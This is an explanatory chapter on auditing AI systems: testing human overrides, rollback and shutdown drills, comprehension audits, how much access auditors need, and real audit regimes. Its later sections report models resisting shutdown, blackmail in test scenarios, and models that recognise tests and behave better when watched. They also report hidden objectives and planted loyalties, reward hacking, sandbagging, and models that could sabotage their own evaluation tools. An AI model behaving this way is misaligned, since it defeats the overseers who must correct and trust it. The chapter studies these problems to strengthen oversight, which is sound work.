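A second auditor takes 50 old claims that the model flagged but two investigators independently found to be honest. The auditor changes the names and dates and slips the claims into the officers' queue, five a week for ten weeks, among the 36 or so real flags that arrive each week. The officers overturn 20 and confirm 30. If that rate holds for real claims, each year they treat about 950 of the 1,584 wrongly flagged claimants as suspects. The estimate is rough because there are only 50 test claims, and its 95% confidence interval is about 720 to 1,170 people. Even the lower figure is hard to reconcile with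 what the policy document implies.

The auditor should also plant known frauds among the flagged claims, because a test that used only wrong flags would give a perfect score to officers who overturned every flag. If officers overturned 5 of 50 planted frauds, then at that rate they would confirm 252 frauds over a year, along with the 950 honest claims. Of the people they treated as suspects, 21% would be guilty, compared with 15% of the people the model flagged. If they overturned 20 of the 50, the same rate as for honest claims, the figure would stay at 15% and their review would be no better than the model's flags at identifying fraud.

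The office's ordinary records wouldn't show this. At these rates, officers would overturn 634 wrong flags and 28 correct ones a year, over a third of all flags. Because about 85% of the flags are wrong, this is weaker oversight than it looks.

If the evidence that a claim was honest emerged only during a home visit, an officer working from the form couldn't have found it. The auditor should count such claims separately, because the remedy is to give officers more information, not to tell them to be more careful. The office must also make sure that a test claim never triggers a letter to a real person, and it shouldn't discipline officers for their results, or they may start overturning everything. Staff should know that tests happen, but not when. Knowing this may make them more careful, so the auditor should assume the results are probably somewhat better than their performance before the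 tests began.

### Rolling back and switching off

An override corrects one decision, but a faulty model keeps making new errors. Version 13 flags 9% of honest claims, compared with 4% for version 12, so it wrongly flags about 38 more people each week that the housing office keeps using it. If the office needs three weeks to find the old file, the matching settings and the right software libraries, that adds up to about 114 people.

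In a rollback drill, the auditor asks staff to restore version 12 on a test machine and times them. The fingerprint of the restored file should match the one the auditor recorded, and when the restored model rescores a sample of old claims, the scores should match those in the log. The staff then have to list every claim that version 13 flagged, because restoring version 12 doesn't release the people whose claims are already in the queue. If flagged claims wait ten weeks, the queue will hold hundreds of them.

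Switching off the housing model should do little harm. In a normal week without it, the office would lose about five correct flags, and about 30 honest claimants would avoid a fraud check. But the payment software might be unable to release money without a score. A drill on a quiet day would reveal any such fault before an emergency. It would also show whether the officers can still choose claims to investigate without the model, a skill they may lose if they never use it.

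Other systems are harder to stop. A car traveling at 45 miles an hour can't simply turn off its software, so its makers have to decide what a safe state is and how to reach it. If a hospital turns off a sepsis alert, nurses who had come to depend on it may check patients less often than they did before the hospital introduced it. The auditor should therefore ask whether the shutdown works and what people will do in the hour after it.

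### How much do people need to understand?

Control may require more understanding of the system than verification, validation or security. An auditor can check those three by counting flags, investigating claims and comparing fingerprints, without knowing why a particular claim got its score. But an officer has to decide whether an individual flag is wrong, and can't do that just from knowing that 85% of flags are wrong.

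On the other hand, the officer may need to understand only the claim, not the model. A payslip can prove a flag wrong even if nobody knows why the model raised it. A manager can also switch the model off when the number of flags doubles, without understanding how it works. This argument works well for the housing office, because officers can assess a claim without the model. It is much weaker when people use a system for tasks they couldn't do themselves.

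It also doesn't cover repairs. If the number of flags doubles because of version 13, restoring version 12 would fix the problem. But if the cause is a new form that asks for weekly income, version 12 would make the same mistake. Staff who know how the form, the model and the payment software fit together can quickly tell which is the cause, without knowing what each parameter does.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose auditing this kind of understanding at the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues worry that staff will approve work they don't understand. A comprehension audit measures how well a team understands its work, rather than testing the product.

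1. Auditors choose a piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains a model, and study it without telling the team.
2. They call the people responsible to a meeting at short notice, to make cramming difficult. It resembles the oral examination of a thesis, and the team may not use AI to produce answers.
3. They ask about the design, how the software behaves, the process the team followed, the main findings, and the analysis of the results. The first three require deep understanding and the other two require good familiarity. For each question, at least one person must be able to answer adequately.
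4. They grade the work as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the work until the team has put the problem right. Repeated failures can force the company to withdraw earlier releases.

The auditors would examine only a sample. If teams did not understand a quarter of their work, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If the share were 5%, the auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance.

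Bodkin and colleagues analysed public software projects from 224 organisations and found evidence that human attention is declining. By the second quarter of 2026, human reviewers were leaving 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as reviewers had left on changes in early 2024. The figure was 46% for changes with no detected AI use. This evidence is only suggestive, because a reviewer can read code carefully without commenting on it, and companies may review their private code differently.

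Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit, and Bodkin and colleagues say the grading criteria need refining. They exclude the inner workings of models and the root causes of their behaviour from the audit because nobody in the industry understands these well enough to pass. This limit is sensible, but a team could get full marks without knowing why its model misbehaves, so the audit can't replace explainability where people need it to correct a model.

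Such audits might also make scapegoats of staff. Bodkin and colleagues cite Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could not understand or control. Their proposal makes understanding a collective duty and forbids companies to punish individuals for a poor result. The same rules would suit the housing office. An auditor there could spend an hour asking the manager and the technical staff what would happen if the form changed and who could switch off the model.

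### Systems that might resist being stopped

We have assumed so far that the system has no reason to resist being stopped. Russell and colleagues were less sure this would hold for very capable future systems. They argued in 2015 that a system which chooses whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid anything that would prevent it from continuing, including being switched off or given another purpose. This would apply even to a system with no fear of death. Suppose the housing office told an AI agent to clear a backlog of claims by Friday, but the manager planned to shut it down on Wednesday. An agent that judged plans only by whether they cleared the backlog would prefer one that delayed the shutdown. Russell and colleagues called systems that don't behave this way "corrigible", and thought researchers could make progress on designing them.

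Seth and Sankarapu describe tests in which models from several leading developers resorted to blackmail or leaked information when the scenario involved conflicting goals. In later work, operational controls made blackmail much rarer, but Seth and Sankarapu conclude that the underlying tendency persisted. Such scenarios show what models can do under pressure, but they are weak evidence of how often an agent would resist an ordinary shutdown.

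Developers are giving agents longer tasks. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work as of August 2026, meaning that it did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected it and approved the result. The law has not always kept up. California's SB-1047 would have required a way to shut models down, but the governor vetoed it, and Seth and Sankarapu note that its successor, SB-53, dropped the requirement.

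An auditor can't prove by testing that an agent will never resist correction or shutdown. As Seth and Sankarapu point out, a model that hides a tendency during a test produces the same record as a model that doesn't have it. But the auditor can check that the off switch doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Staff should be able to cancel the agent's passwords and stop the computers it runs on, and the agent should have no permission to change these controls. The shutdown drill should cover any copies of the agent and any tasks it has scheduled for later, and it should take place in the middle of a job. If staff stop an agent that has paid 140 of 300 landlords, they need to know which 160 are still unpaid.

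## How much access does an auditor need?

How much access an auditor needs depends on what they are checking. Counting wrong flags requires only a set of past claims and the model's answers to them. A rollback drill requires staff and an old model file. The auditor has to look inside a lender's software to check that it never reads an applicant's postcode. Auditors disagree about how much of the work they can do with outputs alone.

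### What each kind of access makes possible

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) lists the techniques that each level of access allows. With black-box access, an auditor can run test cases and search by trial and error for inputs that cause failures. White-box access also lets the auditor use the model's internal calculations to guide that search, study which parts of the model produce an output, and train the model a little further to see whether it has a harmful ability it doesn't normally show. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, the source code and the developer's own test results, but the auditor can't run tests without access to the model itself.

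| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | How the system treats the cases tried, and whether groups get different results | Rare failures on other inputs, and which facts the model uses |
| Internals | Whether the model uses a certain fact, and some failures that trial and error misses | What data went into the model, and what staff do with its outputs |
| Documents, data and staff | Who approved what, which data the developers used, and which faults they already knew about | Whether the records match the system that is running |

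An auditor can also have intermediate, or grey-box, access, which might show the probability the model assigned to each possible answer but not the model's parameters. Casper and colleagues use "de facto white-box" for access that lets an auditor run any procedure on a model without being able to copy it, as when an auditor works on the developer's own machines (described under security).

In early 2024, as far as the public knew, developers of leading models had given outside auditors black-box access and a few documents. Casper and colleagues note that Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. They call that claim unsubstantiated.

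### The dispute over output-only audits

Casper and colleagues argue that audits based on outputs have five weaknesses. Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, answered each of them in *Black box auditing is fine* (mathbabe, 2024).

| Casper and colleagues | O'Neil |
|---|---|
| There are too many possible inputs, so auditors rely on rules of thumb and miss unusual failures | Auditors use all the historical data they can get, which shows how the system treated real people |
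| Auditors can't study parts of a system separately, such as a filter on its inputs | An audit decides whether something is going wrong, not where |
| Results can mislead, because a system can pass a discrimination test and still reason in a biased way | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests |
| Explanations based on outputs alone are often unreliable | Explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense, so auditors should test for harm |
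| Outputs give little help with fixing a fault | Repairs are for engineers, and an auditor who also did them would have a conflict of interest |

The two sides agree on the facts about separate parts and repairs but disagree about the auditor's job. O'Neil's narrower view fits the definition of an audit as a check of claims against a standard, but some claims are about a single part. If a company says its filter blocks 99% of dangerous questions, an auditor who can only test the filter and the chatbot together can't tell which one refused a question.

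They also agree that explanations based on outputs are unreliable. O'Neil concludes that auditors should ignore explanations. That works for testing a claim that a system doesn't harm a group, but it doesn't help a customer who has a legal right to know which principles a company actually applied, as the customer in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* did.

They disagree about inputs because they address different questions. Real records are better than invented applications for finding out how a lender treated Black applicants last year, because they cover the people who actually applied. But an auditor can learn little from them about inputs that nobody has sent yet, including a planted trigger, and no records exist before release.

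The dispute about misleading results is harder to settle. Suppose a lender's model relies on postcodes, but the effects happen to balance out between two groups this year, so the model passes every test. Then one group starts moving to cheaper districts, and the lender refuses its members more often. Repeated tests would reveal this, but only after the lender had refused some people unfairly. An auditor who could see how the model used postcodes might have warned about it earlier. O'Neil's approach is reasonable if the harm is gradual and someone can put it right, but much less so if a single failure would be disastrous.

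### The least access that will do

In *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, Cen and Alur try to identify the minimum access an effective audit requires, since companies want to protect trade secrets and auditors have limited money and staff.

With black-box access, the company doesn't have to reveal its secrets, the same test still works after the company retrains the model, and the auditor can repeat it often. But an auditor can't tell from outputs alone what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and outputs may not be enough for a court to decide who is responsible. Cen and Alur would fill those gaps with other evidence, and think that auditors often don't need full access to the training process.

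Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption and abandons it only if the results would be very unlikely if it were true. They compare the choice of presumption to the burden of proof in law. The invented housing office promised to flag at most 4% of honest claims, and its auditor tested 2,000 of them. An auditor who presumes that the office breaks the limit would clear it at 65 false flags or fewer, while one who presumes that it complies would find a breach only at about 96 or more. For any count in between, the presumption decides the result. Reading the model's parameters wouldn't settle such a case, though a larger sample might.

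Cen and Alur also say that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to match how the AI would behave in practice. They contrast this with an audit of a company's hiring staff, who can easily behave differently while being watched. The guarantee holds for a fixed formula such as the lender's scorecard, which gives the same answer whoever asks. It doesn't hold if the model, or the company running it, can distinguish a test from real use.

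### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments now ask for claims that outside auditors don't have the access to check. For each of 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, they compared the level of access that its accepted evidence assumes with the level that independent evaluators can normally get. They call the difference the audit gap. Financial auditors have long written about a similar gap between what they can verify and what readers of company accounts expect of them.

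California's SB-53 has one of the widest gaps, because checking its claims about catastrophic risk requires access to a model's internals that outside evaluators don't routinely have. Secure access arrangements could in principle close the gap in the EU AI Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. Singapore's testing framework, AI Verify, rates best among the paper's seven main cases, because output tests can settle many of the claims it covers. The general pattern is more reliable than any single rating, because the ratings depend partly on judgement about what evaluators should be able to obtain, and only four of the 21 instruments were checked against the original legal texts.

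A safety claim is called fragile if independent parties can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence isn't of a kind that supports the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. For example, a developer might support "our model has no hidden objective" with 10,000 harmless test conversations. Anyone with access could repeat the conversations, but they may not show how the model would behave when it doesn't detect a test.

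Seth and Sankarapu sort claims by the evidence that can support them:

| Claim | Tests of behaviour | Evidence from inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias or lack of robustness stays within a limit | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has a certain capability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| The model does not deceive | Insufficient | Needed |

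A single success shows that a model can do something, but many failures don't show that it can't. The table has no row for the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, which belongs with claims about hidden objectives because a model might fail the tests on purpose. Seth and Sankarapu do say elsewhere that behaviour can't establish limits on catastrophic capabilities.

### Can good behaviour rule out a hidden objective?

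One argument, which also limits what shutdown tests can show, is that a model that successfully hides something leaves the same record as a model with nothing to hide. The argument is logically sound, but it only applies to a model that hides perfectly. If a model sometimes gives itself away, passing a test is some evidence that it has nothing to hide, and an auditor can calculate how strong that evidence is.

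Suppose that 5% of models hide a fault, that a faulty model passes the test 90% of the time, and that a sound model always passes. Of 1,000 models, 50 are faulty and 45 of those pass, along with all 950 sound ones. So 45 of the 995 models that pass are faulty, or 4.5%. The test has lowered the probability of a fault only from 5% to 4.5%. In general,

probability of a fault after a pass = h·m / (h·m + 1 − h)

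where h is the share of models that are faulty and m is the chance that a faulty one passes. With h at 5%, the results are:

| Chance that a faulty model passes | Probability of a fault after a pass |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 0.5% |

Repeating the test helps only if the same faulty model can pass one run and fail another. If each faulty model has an independent 90% chance of passing each time, only 35% of them pass ten tests, and the probability of a fault falls from 4.5% after one pass to 1.8% after ten. If instead nine in ten faulty models recognise every test and always behave well, while the tenth always fails, 90% would still pass a single test, but the probability of a fault would remain 4.5% after ten passes.

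So behaviour provides evidence about hidden objectives, and the amount depends mainly on m. Seth and Sankarapu are right that this evidence is too weak when models are good at hiding. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, suggests measuring the abilities that would help a model evade detection, such as noticing a test, to decide how far to trust a clean result. A developer would then not have to simply assume a value for m.

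The same formula applies to evidence from inside the model. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If those rates carried over from single responses to whole models, a pass would lower the probability of a fault from 5% to about 0.3%. This is a big assumption, because the researchers already had examples of deception to test the probes on, whereas an auditor looking for an unknown objective has none. Access to a model's internals can't guarantee that it has no faults either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, in some simple models, someone could plant a trigger that an auditor with all the parameters would not find.

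Seth and Sankarapu accept that interpretability isn't ready to close the gap. They propose a voluntary trial in which a developer supports a precise claim, such as that the model refuses to help make biological weapons, with three kinds of evidence: a probe, an experiment that disables the parts thought to cause the refusals, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent verifier would repeat the work on secure hardware and publish the result even if the claim failed. They think this is partly feasible now for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They would revise their position if evaluators began routinely catching hidden objectives before release without looking inside models, or if the internal evidence proved no better than well-designed behavioural tests.

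### Searching for faults that researchers have planted

Researchers can plant hidden faults in a model to estimate how often audits miss them. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit the scoring that developers use in training, known as reward hacking, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. According to Seth and Sankarapu, the teams with interpretability tools did clearly better than the one without access to the training data. That suggests access matters, but four teams is a very small sample. Even if access made no difference, there would be a one-in-four chance that the one team to fail was the one with the least access.

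In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent that could repeat the search many times. They built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as always flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. The agent questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right.

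The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with an ordinary chat window and 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second AI model to produce many varied prompts. No tool that read the models' internals did as well. Those tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it on the models with the strongest training against confession.

The agent often ignored useful tools or followed false leads, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. In one case, the audited model's hidden fault was writing code that just returned the expected answers to programming tests. A tool that reads internal activity pointed to the format of such tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Access to internals is therefore of limited use to an auditor who can't interpret them. The agent was Claude Haiku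 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger model might use the tools better.

These results are consistent with the 2025 experiment. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't give their agent the training data, which may be more useful than the parameters for finding out what somebody taught a model. They also planted the behaviours through narrow extra training, which may make those behaviours easier to find than accidental faults.

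Even so, a clean result may be only weak evidence that a model is sound. On the models hardest to audit, the agent succeeded 22.2% of the time, averaged over all the tools. If an audit missed the other 77.8% and never raised a false alarm, a clean result would lower a 5% probability of a fault to 3.9%. The benchmark measures how well an auditor finds faults, but not how often it would raise a false alarm on a sound model, because every model has something to find and the agent always makes ten guesses.

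How well an output-only audit works may also depend on whether the model reveals what the auditor is looking for. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent looked for biases planted in a set of clinical models. The more often a model openly used its bias in its written reasoning, the more often the agent found it from outputs alone (correlation 0.79). This is worrying because written reasoning isn't always faithful. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), audits of outputs never found a planted loyalty unless the auditor already knew whom the model favoured.

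### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so the results may not carry over to real use. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that this was one of several problems making frontier models harder to oversee, based on tests the institute ran before models' release. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

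凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, and that OpenAI found in its own tests that AI agents wrote down much less of their reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching.

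A model that suspects it is being tested hasn't necessarily recognised a test, and it may be just as suspicious in real use. An auditor therefore needs to know how often it suspects a test in each setting. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tasks where it doesn't suspect a test, and never where it does. If it suspects one in 96% of test runs, then 1,000 runs contain only 40 in which it might misbehave, and there is a 67% chance that the auditor sees no misbehaviour. If it suspects a test in only 20% of real tasks, it will misbehave in about eight of every 1,000. If it suspected a test in 96% of real tasks too, it would misbehave as rarely there as in the test, and the test results would be accurate. Outsiders would usually need the operator's records to find out how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use.

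There is evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model, released in 2025, called out evaluators or refused to answer about 13% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed internal activity that seemed to represent that the tests were artificial, the model mentioned tests much less and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness accounted for only part of its good results. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles, but said it couldn't rule out that awareness was partly responsible for the low rates of deception it had measured.

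The 13% and 96% figures come from different measures, so they don't show how quickly awareness has grown. But OpenAI compared its own models and found more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to a passage from its safety documentation that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Models' awareness of being tested has already limited what outside evaluators can conclude. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found no serious misalignment in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't think it could learn much without substantial further experiments, according to a passage quoted by Ivanov. In UK AISI's tests, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but the institute couldn't rule out that knowing about the evaluation changed their behaviour.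 Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals, partly to look for awareness of being tested that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment supports this, because nobody could have done it through a chat window. The experiment has limits, because suppressing one kind of internal activity may have other effects, and the researchers may not have found all the activity linked to recognizing a test.

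Making tests more realistic also helps, though Anthropic says it can't yet perfectly measure a model's awareness of being tested. Records of real use avoid much of the problem because the model handled those cases before the audit began, which is a strong point in favour of O'Neil's method. The method works best when harm is visible in the records, as a pattern of loan refusals is, and less well when an AI agent misbehaves by leaving something out of its own reports.

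Taylor's personal view is that people can usually find hidden goals today if someone designed them into a model and the model is aware of them, but that current conditions may be unusually easy. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which introduces an earlier report that drew on 25 expert interviews, treats auditing before release, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident as separate parts of oversight. The distinction is useful because good records of real use can reveal a fault that a model concealed in the pre-release audit.

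### Operators who prepare for the audit

An operator can also recognise a test, and has a stronger incentive than a model to pass it. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the tests can adjust a system's outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaws. They add that people can manipulate the common methods for explaining a system from its outputs to make a harmful decision appear to have an acceptable reason.

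Suppose the invented lender's model treats one matched pair of applications in a hundred differently because of the applicants' sex. The 299 pairs would normally expose the difference, but if the lender knows which pairs the auditor will send, it can correct those results and appear fair. The pairs must therefore be new to the lender, and even then the test fails if the lender can tell which requests come from the auditor and handles them separately. The auditor would then have to compare the test results with real decisions from the same period, or send applications the way ordinary customers do.

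Social scientists have long used covert tests for this reason. Cen and Alur describe a 2004 study in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with invented CVs. Those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than identical ones with African-American-sounding names. The researchers saw only the employers' responses, and the employers couldn't prepare because they didn't know they were being tested. Regulators could test lenders in much the same way, but the method doesn't work for a system that the public can't use.

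An operator may want a model to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities. Kumari reports Anthropic's warning that people could instruct a model to underperform on such tests, or that a model could choose to do so, which is called sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an experiment in which one team trained models to underperform and another tried to identify them. In an easy trial round, the second team had 40 person-hours to examine five models, two of them sandbagging, on eight tasks. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in the full game, access to outputs alone was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

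Auditors with access to a model's internals can still be misled. Seth and Sankarapu point out that a developer could train a model so that its internals look right to a probe, even though the part the probe reads has little to do with how the model behaves. They ask for three kinds of evidence because it is harder to fake all of them at once, and they want an independent body to set the minimum pass marks so that the developer can't negotiate them down.

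Auditors also need their own testing software. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug the software used to evaluate them, so a misaligned model could have sabotaged its own tests. An auditor who uses the developer's test software takes on that risk without being able to see it.

Casper and colleagues want audit reports to state what access the auditors had and which methods they used. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a lender that passed on 300 pairs had seen them beforehand or had no way to recognise them.

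## What have real audit regimes checked?

Most audits that governments and companies have set up so far cover only part of what the four requirements involve. In several, the audited organisation also decides whether the audit applies to it, what evidence the auditor sees or what the public can read.

### Bias audits of hiring tools in New York

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It took effect in July 2023 and applies to software that employers use to score or screen people for jobs and promotions. Each year, the employer must hire an independent auditor and publish the report on its website. It must also tell applicants that it uses the tool.

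The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, then divides each group's rate by the highest one. If a tool selects 30 of 100 white men and 21 of 100 Black women, the ratio for Black women is 0.7. That is below 0.8, the American rule of thumb for possible discrimination. But the law sets no pass mark, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 has complied.

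For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for the audit reports and notices of 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the investigators spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and then asked employers to correct any errors. Of the 267 employers that had open jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted a report, which is about 5%, as in the full sample.

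This doesn't mean 95% of employers broke the law. Some may not use such a tool, and others may have decided the law doesn't cover theirs. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. If two employers use the same software, one could be exempt because its managers say they give the score slightly less weight. Outsiders can't check how managers weigh a score, so they can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem.

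Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, but this is weak evidence about hiring tools in general, because employers with lower ratios may not have published them. A bad report could help someone sue an employer for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the law's maximum penalty of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. The audits are also limited because most employers lease the software, and usually neither they nor their auditors can see the vendor's code or training data.

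The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, but applicants seldom know enough to complain. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review that called the department's enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff found 17 possible breaches at 32 companies where the department had found one. The comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department had trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI. The department promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises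 Improvements*.

The city has a similar problem with its own software. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that state auditors criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. The city replied that its latest annual list contained a record number of tools, but that count doesn't include any tools the agencies left out.

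### Yearly audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, makes clear which services must be audited. The European Commission names the platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and each must undergo an independent audit at least once a year. The list is public, so anyone can see when a required report is missing.

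Platforms must give the auditors access to relevant data and premises and answer their questions, which is much more than New York's auditors can expect. The auditors check compliance with the Act's duties, such as assessing the risks that a platform's recommendation system poses to children. Their opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is fully positive, the platform has a month to report how it will follow the auditors' recommendations or justify not following them. It must then publish the audit report and its response.

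The first reports came out in late 2024. An auditor can check fairly easily that a platform carried out a risk assessment and recorded the results, but it is much harder to judge whether the assessment is right, because there is no agreed measure of how much harm a recommendation system does. The audits can't have prompted the Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million for X in December 2025, because the Commission opened that investigation two years earlier, before any platform had published an audit.

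### Laws that leave most checks to the developer

The EU AI Act comes closest to covering all four requirements. Providers of high-risk systems must declare their systems' accuracy, manage the risks, protect the systems against attack and design them for human oversight (Article 14). They must write technical documentation and build the systems to log events automatically. They must also monitor each system after release and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days.

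Before release, each system must go through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets these requirements. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider carries out the assessment itself. An outside body takes part mainly for some biometric systems and for products such as medical devices, which already need outside assessment under other EU laws. If the invented housing-benefit office bought its model, the supplier would assess its own product. A regulator could ask for the documents later and, as a last resort, the source code.

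Under the Act, a system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. Certificates from outside bodies expire after four or five years, depending on the type of system. There is no record yet of the results of these assessments because the EU has postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The separate duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

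California's SB-53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

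SB-53 does not require an independent audit, though its vetoed predecessor, SB-1047, would have required one every year. A developer can therefore comply by truthfully reporting that no outsider took part. The developer also writes its own framework, and a vague framework is easier to follow than a precise one.

### AstraZeneca's audit of its procedures

Companies also commission audits voluntarily. The drug company AstraZeneca published principles for the ethical use of data and AI in November 2020, and a year later it paid an outside firm to check whether it was following them. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, report what they saw during 12 months inside the company.

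The auditors reviewed the company's overall governance and looked in depth at particular projects that built or used AI. They assessed whether the procedures were sound and complete, and whether staff followed them. They did not read any AI system's source code or test its outputs, as a technical audit would have. The audit was meant for the company's own managers.

Mökander and Floridi found that the main difficulties were common in corporate governance, such as agreeing on standards across a decentralised company, deciding what the audit should cover, and measuring results. AstraZeneca lets each business area design its own AI governance, so the auditors could at least find out whether the areas had understood the principles in the same way.

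One of the principles is a promise of fair treatment in the "outcome distribution of our AI systems". Auditors cannot check that by interviewing staff and reading procedures, because a project could follow every step and still produce a model that works worse for some patients than for others.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In a few reviews that AI companies agreed to, outsiders have looked more closely at the evidence behind safety claims. Anthropic publishes risk reports on its own models every few months. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed parts of these reports and published its opinion.

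In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence didn't support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse questions, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It added that the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it completely.

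METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared later, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field of research. An opinion that only agreed or disagreed with Anthropic would not have shown this.

METR's October review covered a different claim in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), that its models posed little risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, again thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training could be relied on. They called the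 report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

If the models are safe mainly because they lack certain abilities, the finding weakens each time Anthropic releases a more capable one.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, so they checked an argument rather than a system. Examples in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made only small changes to wording and method after Anthropic's comments.

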